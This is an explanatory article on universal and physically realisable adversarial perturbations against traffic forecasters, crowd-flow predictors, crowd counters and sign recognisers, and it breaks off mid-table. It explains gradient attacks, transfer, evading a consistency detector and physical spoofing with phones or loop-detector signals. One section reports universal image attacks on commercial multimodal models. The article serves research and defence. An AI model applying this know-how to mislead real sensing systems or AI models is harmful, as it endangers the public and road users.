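# Universal and physically realisable adversarial perturbations against traffic and crowd sensing

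## What do traffic and crowd sensing systems measure, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, calculated to make the model's output wrong. Most such changes work on only one input, such as one photograph or one half-hour of traffic data. A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change that misleads a model on most inputs. Universality matters for physical attacks because a sticker on a road sign or a phone left in a parked car stays the same while the scene around it changes.

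Much of the early research on these attacks concerned spam filters and image classifiers. Researchers have since turned to the models that cities and vehicles use to count people, forecast traffic and recognise road signs. Those models take widely different inputs, which determine what an attacker would have to do in the street.

### Four kinds of system

City-grid crowd-flow predictors use the positions of phones or vehicles. In *Deep Spatio-Temporal Residual Networks for Citywide Crowd Flows Prediction*, Zhang, Zheng and Qi (2016) divided Beijing into a grid of 32 by 32 cells. For each half-hour, they counted the devices that entered each cell (the inflow) and the devices that left it (the outflow), which gave 2,048 counts in total. Their dataset, TaxiBJ, comes from the GPS records of more than 34,000 taxis, which reported their positions about once a minute. The model takes the counts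 from a series of past half-hours and predicts those for the next one. One purpose is public safety, and Zhang and colleagues cite the crush at Shanghai's New Year celebrations in 2015, which killed 36 people.

Traffic forecasters use fixed sensors on the road instead. Li, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Diffusion Convolutional Recurrent Neural Network*, trained one model on speeds from 207 loop detectors on the highways of Los Angeles County and another on speeds from 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area. A loop detector is a coil of wire in the road surface that responds to the metal of a vehicle above it. The model represents the sensors as points in a network, with stronger links between sensors closer together by road, and predicts future speeds from recent ones. On the Los Angeles data, its average error was 2.77 mph for forecasts 15 minutes ahead and 3.60 mph for forecasts an hour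 ahead.

Crowd counters estimate the number of people in a camera image. Some models produce a density map, which spreads each person over a small area of the image so that the sum over the whole map is the count. Others mark each head with a point, draw a box around each body, or outline each person with a mask, then count the marks. In *HAJJv2-CrowdCount*, AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues (2026) tested one recent point, box and mask model each on video of the Hajj pilgrimage, without training any of them on such footage. In frames with 300 to 1,000 people, the box and mask counters were wrong by more than 300 people on average, and the head-point counter by about 115. In a video with about 1,700 people per frame, the box and mask counters detected almost nobody. These errors occurred with no attack, so a claim that a pattern corrupts a crowd count means little without the error on the same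 scene before the pattern was added.

Sign recognition usually has two stages (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*). A detector finds the sign in the image, and a classifier then labels it, for example as "stop" or "speed limit". A widely used German dataset has 43 such labels. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that a car recognises signs from camera images alone, so a lidar (a laser distance sensor) cannot correct a mistake. Vehicle detectors also take an image and return labelled boxes. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists five attacks on vehicle detectors and classifies all five as stickers.

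The fooling rate, the share of inputs whose label changes, measures the success of an attack on a sign classifier. A traffic forecast or crowd count is always slightly wrong, so the measure there has to be how much the attack increases the error, in miles per hour or in people.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

Write $x$ for the input, $f$ for the model and $\delta$ for the perturbation. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, give the general form of the attacker's problem:

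$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how far the attacked output lies from the original one, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Most commonly, $\varepsilon$ limits each input value separately, so no pixel or sensor reading changes by more than $\varepsilon$ in either direction. An attacker who wants one particular output instead minimises the distance between the model's output and that target. Ali, Butt and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Valid Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attack against Crowd-flow Prediction Models*, use the squared distance between the forecast and the target, $(f(x+\delta) - y_{\text{target}})^2$.

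The cheapest way to find a good $\delta$ is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With $J$ for the model's error, it sets

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ has one number for each input value, positive if raising that value would raise the error and negative if raising it would lower the error. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the error. To push the prediction toward a target, the attacker replaces $J$ with the distance to the target and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

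An invented forecaster with three inputs shows the arithmetic. It predicts the speed at one detector from the current speed there ($x_1$), the current speed at the next detector downstream ($x_2$), and the speed at the first detector ten minutes ago ($x_3$):

$$f(x) = 0.7x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.2x_3$$

The last weight is negative because a road that was faster ten minutes ago is probably slowing down. Readings of 60, 50 and 55 mph give a forecast of 42 + 25 − 11 = 56 mph. Suppose the attacker wants a forecast of 40 mph and may change each reading by at most 2 mph.

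- The squared distance to the target is (56 − 40)² = 256.
- Its gradient is 2 × 16 × (0.7, 0.5, −0.2) = (22.4, 16, −6.4), with signs (+, +, −).
- Stepping against those signs gives $\delta$ = (−2, −2, +2), and the readings become 58, 48 and 57.
- The new forecast is 40.6 + 24 − 11.4 = 53.2 mph.

The forecast has dropped by 2.8 mph, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values (2 × 1.4). A fault that lowered all three readings by 2 mph would have lowered the forecast by only 2 mph, and random errors would have cancelled out on average.

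A drop of 2.8 mph is small, but it came from changing only three inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the shift in a linear model's output equals $\varepsilon$ times the average size of a weight times the number of weights, so it grows with the number of inputs. With 2,048 inputs and an average weight size of 0.01, changing every input by one device could shift a single output by about 20 devices. They argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them. One of their networks misread 89.4% of handwritten digits after an FGSM step changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white.

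In a real network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t))\big)$$

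where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step has left the set. In the three-input example with $\alpha$ = 1, two steps reach (−2, −2, +2). A third would reach (−3, −3, +3), and the projection returns it to (−2, −2, +2). PGD gains nothing there, since the signs of a linear model's gradient never change. On image classifiers, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar errors. They conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better. This is an inference from experiments, though, and not a proof.

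The choice of $S$ is more questionable than the choice of algorithm. A small $\varepsilon$ makes sense for images, where it keeps the change invisible. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, argues that it is the wrong limit for road sensors. An attacker who controls a detector can report any speed within its range, and a false reading stands out when it does not fit the readings from neighbouring detectors or from the minutes before. On this view, a large change that resembles a real traffic jam can be harder to detect than a small one that resembles noise.

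### What the attacker knows

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's structure and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recognises a range of grey-box cases between these, such as an attacker who knows the structure but not the weights. All of these attacks target a trained model. Corrupting the training data is a separate problem called poisoning.

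Zhang notes that deployed forecasters are proprietary, so a realistic attacker usually starts from a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect and may have trained on public data or on the target's own outputs. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate and hopes that it also works on the target. When it does, the attack has transferred, but transfer is often partial. The digit classifier misread 89.4% of images under an attack computed on a network of its own kind, but 40.9% when Goodfellow and colleagues computed the attack on a second network that they had trained to resist attacks. Zhang therefore treats white-box results as an upper bound on what a real attacker could achieve. They remain useful to defenders, who want to know the worst case.

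"Transfer" can also mean that a perturbation still works after a change of setting, for instance from an image file to a photograph of its printout. This is independent of transfer between models, so a pattern may fool several models as a file but none of them when it is printed and mounted on a lamp post.

### From the street to the model

When a car on a Los Angeles highway crosses a loop detector, it disturbs the coil. Roadside electronics register the disturbance as a detection and combine it with detections of other vehicles to produce a speed, which is sent over a network to a database. Li and colleagues combined these readings into five-minute windows, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. If the mean were 50 mph and the standard deviation 20 mph, a window at 60 mph would reach the model as 0.5.

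A digital attacker changes the recorded speed after it leaves the detector, on the network, in the database or in the final array. A physical attacker makes the detector itself record a false event. The attacker could drive real cars slowly over the loop, or use an electromagnetic signal to make the coil register a vehicle that is not there, a technique Zhang cites from earlier work. Someone who opens a roadside cabinet and rewrites the outgoing speeds has still made a digital attack, because the change comes after the detector.

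| System | What a physical attacker changes | What a digital attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd-flow prediction | Phones or vehicles that cross cell borders | Inflow and outflow numbers |
| Traffic forecasting | Vehicles over the loop, or the signal in the coil | Reported speeds |
| Crowd counting | Objects or printed patterns in view of the camera | Pixels |
| Sign and vehicle recognition | The object's surface, the light on it, or the lens | Pixels |

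A physical attacker's change has to survive every later processing step. A disturbance that lowers the measured speed by 20 mph for one minute lowers a plain five-minute average by only 4 mph. In crowd-flow prediction, Ali and colleagues divide each count by 1,000 and cap the result at 1, so ten extra phones raise an input by 0.01, or not at all in a cell that already has 1,000 arrivals. The formulas above allow both increases and decreases, but a person who brings phones into a district can only add to the counts, not remove other people's phones from them.

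In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) distinguished between feeding data directly to a classifier and reaching it through a sensor, such as a camera. They noted that in the second case an attacker cannot count on fine control of single pixels. According to Wei and colleagues, such an attacker can act on the object, in the space between the object and the camera, or on the camera itself. A translucent sticker on the lens is therefore a physical attack, even though it does not change the scene.

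### Three levels of evidence

Published attacks support claims of very different strength, and their titles do not always make the difference clear. At the first level, researchers compute and apply a perturbation using only stored data. A large error on TaxiBJ found this way is good evidence of a weakness in the model, but it does not show whether real taxis could move in a way that produces the altered numbers.

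Work at the second level is still calculation, but under constraints meant to keep the result plausible. Ali and colleagues define two for crowd flow. Consistency requires each half-hour to have the same values every time it enters the model, once as the present and then several more times as history. Validity requires that the inflow of a cell not exceed the total outflow of the cells around it, because devices entering a cell must come from its neighbours. Standard attacks such as PGD violate both constraints. For images, the usual constraints are simulated changes of angle, size and brightness. Pavlitska and colleagues describe one study that put altered signs through 1,000 such transformations but did not test a real sign.

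A perturbation is "physically realisable" if real objects, devices or signals could produce it within stated limits, whether or not anyone has tried. Ali and colleagues use the phrase in their title for an attack they evaluated on TaxiBJ, which places their work at the second level.

The third level requires real objects and real sensors. Kurakin and colleagues reached it by printing altered images on an office printer and photographing the pages with a mobile phone under ordinary indoor light. An image classifier still mislabelled a large share of the images. Physical tests also vary in difficulty. Pavlitska and colleagues credit an early study of stickers on road signs with a two-stage procedure of stationary laboratory trials followed by trials from a moving car. A later study by the same research group used stickers against an object detector but included only the stationary trials.

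## How can one perturbation mislead a model on many different inputs?

FGSM and PGD both start from one particular input, and the change they produce need not work on any other. Linear models are an exception. If a model multiplies its inputs by weights $w$ and adds up the results, then

$$f(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta = f(x) + w\cdot\delta$$

and the shift $w\cdot\delta$ is the same whatever $x$ is. In the invented forecaster above, the change (−2, −2, +2) lowered the forecast by 2.8 mph. On a slower afternoon with readings of 30, 25 and 40 mph, it lowers a forecast of 25.5 mph to 22.7 mph, the same drop. No other change within the limit of 2 mph per reading lowers either forecast by more. For an attacker who simply wants low forecasts, the best perturbation is therefore already universal.

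Linear classifiers are harder to attack with a single perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and an FGSM step of a quarter of the pixel range raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. The attack used the same pattern for every image, but it had to add the pattern to one digit and subtract it from the other. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that one fixed vector can fool a two-class linear classifier on only half the data if the classes are equally common. This limit matters less when there are more labels. Pushing every image toward the same one of 43 equally common road-sign labels would change about 98% of the labels.

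Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from the linear case that perturbations should transfer from one input to another, since the direction of a perturbation matters more than the input it is added to. But a neural network's gradient varies with the input, so it does not follow that a single small perturbation will mislead the network on most inputs.

### The definition and the algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that such changes exist for image classifiers. They write $v$ for the perturbation and $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that the model gives to $x$, and set two conditions:

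$$\|v\|_p \le \xi$$

$$P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The first condition limits the size of the perturbation to $\xi$. With $p = \infty$, the limit applies to each pixel separately, so $\xi$ is the same as $\varepsilon$ above. With $p = 2$, it applies to the length of the whole vector, which allows a large change to a few pixels if the others change little. The second condition requires a fooling rate of at least $1-\delta$ on images drawn from the same source. Here $\delta$ is the share of images on which the attack may fail, not the perturbation. The required rate is a matter of choice, and Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) note in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* that no natural cutoff separates universal perturbations from other perturbations.

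The algorithm builds $v$ from a set of sample images:

1. Start with $v = 0$.
2. Add $v$ to the next image. If this changes the image's label, move on to the following image.
3. If it does not, find the smallest extra change that takes the perturbed image across a decision boundary, the border between two labels. Add that change to $v$.
4. If $v$ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest vector that does not.
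5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set. If it is still too low, go through the images again.

An invented classifier with two inputs shows the procedure. It takes the speeds at two detectors and returns "congested" if either speed is 40 mph or less, and "clear" otherwise. The attacker may change each speed by at most 5 mph, and wants to change the labels of at least three of these four samples, all of them "clear":

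| Sample | Speeds with the current $v$ added | Smallest extra change | New $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (43, 60) | (43, 60) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) |
| (60, 44) | (57, 44) | (0, −4) | (−3, −4) |
| (44, 47) | (41, 43) | (−1, 0) | (−4, −4) |
| (46, 65) | (42, 61) | (−2, 0) | (−5, −4) |

The last step would have produced (−6, −4), but the budget limits it to (−5, −4). The fourth sample, now at (41, 61), is still "clear", but the other three are "congested". The fooling rate is therefore 75%, and the algorithm stops. The same $v$ also works on a sample that was not used to compute it, such as (45, 70). It fails on (70, 70), which is too far from the boundary, and on anything already "congested", because lower speeds cannot change that label.

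The resulting perturbation depends on the order of the images. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled them, they obtained perturbations that were almost perpendicular to each other and still met both conditions. A network can therefore have many universal perturbations, which is one reason retraining it on a few of them gives limited protection.

Later methods are simpler. Park and colleagues use PGD, but average the error over a batch of images before each step:

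$$\min_{\|v\|\le\varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(x+v),\, t)\big]$$

Here $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $L$ measures how far the model's output is from $t$. This version also works for forecasting models, since $L$ can be the distance between the forecast and a target speed or count.

### The first results on photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 images, about ten per label, and tested it on 50,000 others. Each pixel could change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, yet the perturbations fooled the networks on 77.8% to 93.7% of the unseen images. In a comparison on one network with $p = 2$, a universal perturbation fooled it on 85% of images, while random vectors of the same length did so on only 10%.

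The attack also needed little data. With 500 sample images, fewer than one per label, the fooling rate on GoogLeNet was still above 30%. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a later method that exceeded 60% with only 64 images. It also lists later fooling rates of about 95% on VGG-19, compared with 77.8% for the original algorithm.

Each perturbation also worked to some extent on networks other than its own:

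| Network used to compute the perturbation | Fooling rate on that network | Lowest rate on the other five | Highest rate on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% | 74.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% | 46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% | 73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% |

The perturbation computed from VGG-19 had a fooling rate above 53% on every other network. Its rate was highest on VGG-16, a closely related network, and transfer between less similar networks often gave rates below 50%. The fooling rate is also a generous measure, because it counts a change from one breed of terrier to another as a success. All of these attacks were digital. Even for their example phone photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the perturbation after the photograph was taken.

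### Why such perturbations exist

#### Shared boundaries

The original explanation is that the decision boundaries near different images face in related directions. For each image, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest change that alters its label. This change meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows which way the boundary faces near that image. If these directions were unrelated, a universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random vector with the same effect, or roughly 20,000 units on ImageNet. The actual perturbations were 2,000 units long.

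The shortest changes had much in common. The researchers extracted the 100 most important directions from them, a tiny part of the space of possible changes, which has about 155,000 dimensions for a colour image 227 pixels square. A random vector drawn from those directions alone fooled the network on 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. This was still well below the 85% that the algorithm achieved.

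In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first assumed that the decision boundary near each image is flat. They proved that if the directions these boundaries face lie mostly in a space of $m$ dimensions, a single vector with a length of order $\sqrt{m}$ can fool the classifier on most images, provided it may be added to some and subtracted from others. A fixed sticker cannot change sign from one image to the next, so the result does not fully cover a physical attack. In deep networks, $m$ is also too large for the theorem to explain perturbations as small as the ones observed.

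A single perturbation can mislead a model on more images when the decision boundary curves around them. Suppose the nearest point of the boundary is 1 unit from an image. If the boundary is flat, a step parallel to it never crosses it. If the boundary bends around the image in an arc of radius 13, a step in the same direction crosses it after 5 units, and with a radius of 5 it crosses after 3. A step in the opposite direction works equally well, so the sign of the perturbation does not matter. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that small universal perturbations exist whenever the boundary bends this way along the same directions for most images.

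They tested this on a small network that sorts tiny images into ten classes, using 100 training images to compute its shared curved directions. Random vectors drawn from those directions had a fooling rate of nearly 85% on new images, about as high as the original algorithm's. The flat model could not match this. Two different networks also shared some of these directions, which would explain why the perturbations transfer between models. The fooling test is strong evidence for the small network. The evidence for a larger network trained on ImageNet is less direct. Its boundary was strongly curved along a universal perturbation and nearly flat in random directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) adds that networks trained to resist attacks have flatter boundaries, and that penalising curvature during training gives comparable resistance.

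This seems to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, who blamed vulnerability on networks being too linear. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, offer a way to reconcile the two accounts. They moved many images along the most curved directions of several networks and plotted the score of one class. In one network, adding a faint diamond pattern raised the score for "frog", and it did so by a similar amount for nearly every image. Along such a direction $d$, the score was approximately

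$$F(x) \approx G(x_d) + H(x_{\text{rest}})$$

where $x_d$ is the amount of the pattern in the image and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else. A linear model has the same form, with a straight line for $G$. What makes a perturbation universal, on this reading, is that its effect does not depend on the rest of the input, and a curved $G$ allows that as well as a straight one.

Jetley and colleagues also found that the networks classify ordinary images mainly by these same directions. When they kept only the most curved directions of each image, the networks often retained most of their accuracy, while the flattest directions contributed very little. A defender who suppresses the directions open to attack will therefore lose some accuracy on clean images.

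#### Dominant labels

Another possible explanation is that some labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from anywhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested this after finding that a universal perturbation caused GoogLeNet to assign images from most classes to a few "dominant" labels.

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, searched for perturbations that, when added to a photograph, make a network give the same output as it gives for the perturbation alone. VGG-19 labels one of these perturbations "common iguana", and when it was added to test photographs, the network gave 92.9% of them the same label. Across four networks, between 77.5% and 92.9% of photographs received the perturbation's own label.

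Region size cannot be the whole explanation, however. When Ye and colleagues computed the patterns from a different collection of photographs, the dominant label stayed the same for VGG-19 and ResNet-152 but changed from "sock" to "church" for VGG-16. Evidently, several labels can dominate in one network, and the sample images help determine which one does.

#### The perturbation as the signal

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue that a network treats a perturbed photograph as if the perturbation were the picture and the photograph were noise, the reverse of how people see it. They fed VGG-19 a photograph, a perturbation and the sum of the two, and recorded the output score for every label each time. They then measured how closely the scores for the sum correlated with the scores for each part.

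They first checked this measure on pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph had the higher correlation. When a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" was added to a photograph, the scores for the sum correlated with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph. A perturbation computed for a single image gave the opposite result. Its own scores resembled those of noise, and it worked only when added to that image. The contrast was weaker for universal perturbations with no target label.

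If the photographs are only background noise, an attacker should not need the ones on which the network was trained. Replacing the original training images with photographs from an unrelated collection lowered the fooling rate of this group's method from 95.0% to 91.6% on VGG-19, and from 90.1% to 79.9% on ResNet-152, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. An attacker who lacks a city's own camera footage may therefore lose little by using other pictures, at least in a white-box attack.

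Experiments by Park and colleagues partly support this account. They computed universal perturbations for a network with ten classes, cut each into random patches and tested the patches separately. The most effective patches contained shapes a person could recognise as the target, such as a bird's head. The universal perturbations also kept some of their effect when shifted across the image, whereas perturbations made for a single image did no better than chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. This difference matters outdoors because a pattern rarely falls on exactly the same pixels in different images.

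In another experiment, however, Park and colleagues gave each training image a random label and added a perturbation that made an existing network predict that label. Only the perturbation linked the image to its label. A new network trained on these images classified 74.5% of ordinary test images correctly when the perturbations were specific to each image, but only 23.2% when they were universal, compared with 10% expected by chance. The universal perturbations were also worse at making other networks predict the target label.

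Zhang, Benz and colleagues measured how strongly a perturbation controls an existing network, whereas Park and colleagues measured how much a new network can learn from it about real birds and cars. These results are compatible because a perturbation can control an existing network very well even if a new network learns little from it. The finding on transfer is also consistent with the table above. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label as a success, while Park and colleagues counted only changes to the target label and compared universal perturbations with image-specific ones.

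The geometric and feature-based accounts overlap more than their wording suggests, because the curved directions that Jetley and colleagues describe are also features that the network uses. Neither account applies directly to forecasting. A traffic forecaster has no decision boundary, so a constant change to the input misleads it if the gradient's signs stay mostly the same from one input to the next. Researchers have to test this condition separately for each kind of model, as they have for crowd-flow predictors.

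### Five meanings of "universal"

Researchers use the word for several different achievements, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Universal across | The same change still works when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | the rest of the data is different | One set of false speeds misleads a forecaster on any day |
| Time steps | it stays in place as time passes | A group of phones distorts every half-hour's forecast |
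| Models | a different model processes the data | One sticker deceives cars from two manufacturers |
| Objects | it is on a different object | One pattern hides both a van and a hatchback |
| Viewpoints | the sensor moves | One poster works from 5 metres and from 50 |

Universality across time steps is a strict requirement because forecasters use each reading more than once. In the linear forecaster, the change (−2, −2, +2) lowers the first detector's current reading by 2 mph and raises its reading from ten minutes ago by 2 mph. Ten minutes later, the lowered reading has become the old one, so it is 2 mph too low when it should be 2 mph too high for the attack to work as planned. An attacker who keeps the change constant has to use (−2, −2, −2), which lowers every forecast by 2.0 mph instead of 2.8.

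An attack can also transfer well between models and still fail on new inputs. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier attack that computes a perturbation on public models and uses it against commercial ones. Against GPT-4o, the perturbations succeeded on 93.0% of the images for which they had been computed, but only 3.3% of the time on new images.

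Universality across models matters to anyone who attaches a pattern to a building or sign, because vehicles with different software will pass it. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about driving systems that combine image and language models, and reports finding no earlier tests of universal attacks on them. Universality across objects can be a disadvantage because, according to the survey by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, an attack on every class at once is easy to notice. Some researchers therefore design perturbations that affect only chosen classes.

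Viewpoint is the hardest of the five to judge from stored images. A shift of a few pixels, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues, is much milder than a change of angle or distance. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) attacks a 3D vision model that takes several views of a scene, but its method generates the perturbations in real time as it alters the images, which someone who prints a pattern beforehand cannot do.

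### Current vision encoders

The early experiments used older networks, most of them much smaller than today's. Many current systems use a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. CLIP, a common family of encoders, learns from pairs of images and captions to give a picture and its description similar numbers. It can classify road signs without training on them by choosing the label whose text best matches the image.

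Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single perturbation against up to 64 public CLIP encoders. At each step, their method selects only a few of these encoders, favouring those the perturbation has not yet misled. It aims to change the numbers an encoder outputs for an image as much as possible while altering no pixel by more than 12 on a scale of 0 to 255.

They tested the attack on nine encoders that were not among the surrogates and measured success as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed. This share averaged 75.6% over eight image collections, compared with 48.4% for a perturbation computed on one encoder. On the German traffic-sign dataset, it was 89.4%, so an encoder that read half of the signs correctly before the attack would read about 5% of all the signs correctly afterwards. A network trained specifically on road signs might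 react differently.

The attack's results varied more on complete vision-language models, which pass the encoder's output to a language model. Its strongest version removed 64.1% of BLIP2's captioning score on a standard test and 29.6% of LLaVA's. On one question-answering test, the attack removed only 4.0% of MiniGPT-4's accuracy. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) suggests that results vary because different encoders give weight to different parts of the same image, and the parts that matter to an encoder are often not those the full model uses for its answer.

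The more ambitious attack by Lu and colleagues tries to make commercial models describe any photograph as if it showed a chosen target image. They computed each perturbation from 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. It succeeded on 61.7% of the new photographs with GPT-4o and 56.7% with Gemini 2.0, but on only 15.9% with Claude. When they used two sample photographs instead of 20, the rate on GPT-4o was only 9.0%. They counted an attack as successful if a language model gave the descriptions of the altered photograph and the target a similarity score above 0.3, which is a low bar. GPT-4o mentioned all three of the target's keywords in only 9.9% of cases. The companies have since replaced all three models.

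These studies show that universal perturbations are not limited to the networks of 2016. They also make black-box attacks more plausible, because anyone can download dozens of encoders to use as surrogates. The choice of surrogate still matters. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on convolutional networks, the older design, work poorly on transformers, the newer one, while perturbations computed on transformers work better on convolutional networks.

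The patterns fit the view that a universal perturbation acts as a signal. Many of the patterns Huang and colleagues computed look like buildings mixed with fragments of text, and encoders trained on aerial and satellite images produced patterns that resemble such images. But the main reported figures come from digital attacks, which add a faint, perfectly aligned pattern to every pixel of a stored image. A poster covers only part of the camera's view. A translucent sticker on the lens could cover all of it but would blur any fine detail.

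## Can one constant perturbation mislead a crowd-flow predictor, and could anyone produce it?

A crowd-flow predictor uses each half-hour of data several times, so a constant perturbation has to work in every position of the model's input at once. Ali and colleagues computed such perturbations for three models and describe their work as the first study of attacks on crowd-flow prediction. They also designed a detector, tried to evade it, and simulated an attacker with a limited number of phones or vehicles. Their preprint appeared in 2023 and the journal version in June 2024.

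### The data and the three models

Each of the 1,024 cells in the TaxiBJ grid is about 1 km wide. In most tests, the models receive the counts for the current half-hour and the five before it, so the input covers three hours and contains 6 × 2,048 = 12,288 numbers.

The three models differ in what their design assumes about the city:

- The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) passes all the numbers through layers of weighted sums. Nothing in its design indicates which cells are next to each other.
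- STResnet, from Zhang and colleagues, treats the grid as an image. Each layer combines a cell with the cells around it, so deeper versions take in a wider area.
- The temporal graph convolutional network (TGCN) treats cells as points in a network and passes information between connected points.

STResnet generally had the lowest error on clean data. Adding layers did not reliably improve any of the models, and a longer history made most of them slightly worse.

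Ali and colleagues simplified STResnet to compare the models fairly. The original by Zhang and colleagues has separate branches for the last few half-hours, the same time on previous days and the same time in previous weeks, and it also uses weather and holiday dates. An attack that began this morning would affect only the first branch, because affecting the others would require devices that were already moving yesterday and last week. The results for the simplified model may therefore overstate the danger to the original.

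### Consistency

The detector, CaV-detect, tests whether an input is consistent and valid. To check consistency, it stores earlier inputs and compares them with the history in the current one. It adds up the absolute differences and flags the input if the total is above zero.

Standard attacks fail this test because they start afresh every half-hour. Take an invented model that reads three half-hours, and an attacker who may change each count by 5. Suppose the most damaging change is +5 to the newest and oldest counts and −5 to the middle one. The inflow of one cell then looks like this:

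| Half-hour | True inflow | Recomputed attack, input at 10:00 | Recomputed attack, input at 10:30 | Constant attack, input at 10:00 | Constant attack, input at 10:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 40 | 45 | – | 45 | – |
| 9:30 | 44 | 39 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 10:00 | 47 | 52 | 42 | 52 | 52 |
| 10:30 | 50 | – | 55 | – | 55 |

Under the recomputed attack, the 9:30 count rises from 39 to 49 and the 10:00 count drops from 52 to 42. These differences total 20, and the detector flags the input. Under the constant attack, both counts stay the same and the score is zero.

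A perturbation does not have to be constant to pass the consistency check, though. An attacker could add five devices at 9:00, none at 9:30 and three at 10:00, as long as nobody altered those counts afterwards. Real devices always pass, however they move, because the system measures each half-hour only once. The check detects someone who rewrites stored data, but it does not stop a physical attack. Ali and colleagues keep physical perturbations constant for a separate, practical reason, because otherwise the attacker must keep relocating devices or own enough of them to switch some on and off.

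A constant attack also needs time to build up. If a digital attacker added 5 to the whole history at once, the older counts would no longer match the stored ones. To avoid this mismatch, the attacker must change only the newest counts at each step, so that the perturbation spreads through the history as time passes. The input covers the current half-hour and the five before it, so the attack reaches full strength only once it has affected three hours of data. The experiments add the perturbation to every half-hour in the input, so they test an attack already at full strength.

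### Validity

Validity limits a cell's outflow in the same way as its inflow. For a cell $p$ with surrounding cells $A(p)$, it requires

$$\text{in}(p) \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} \text{out}(q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{out}(p) \le \sum_{q \in A(p)} \text{in}(q)$$

Here $A(p)$ contains the 24 cells within two steps of $p$, counting diagonal steps. Two steps is a reasonable allowance for TaxiBJ, because taxis report their position about once a minute and one would need to drive at about 120 km/h to get beyond these cells between reports.

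A city of four cells, A to D, arranged in a square is small enough to check by hand. Every cell is a neighbour of every other. Suppose that in one half-hour three devices move from A to B, two from B to D, one from D to C and two from C to A.

| Cell | Inflow | Outflow of the other cells | Outflow | Inflow of the other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
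| D | 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 |

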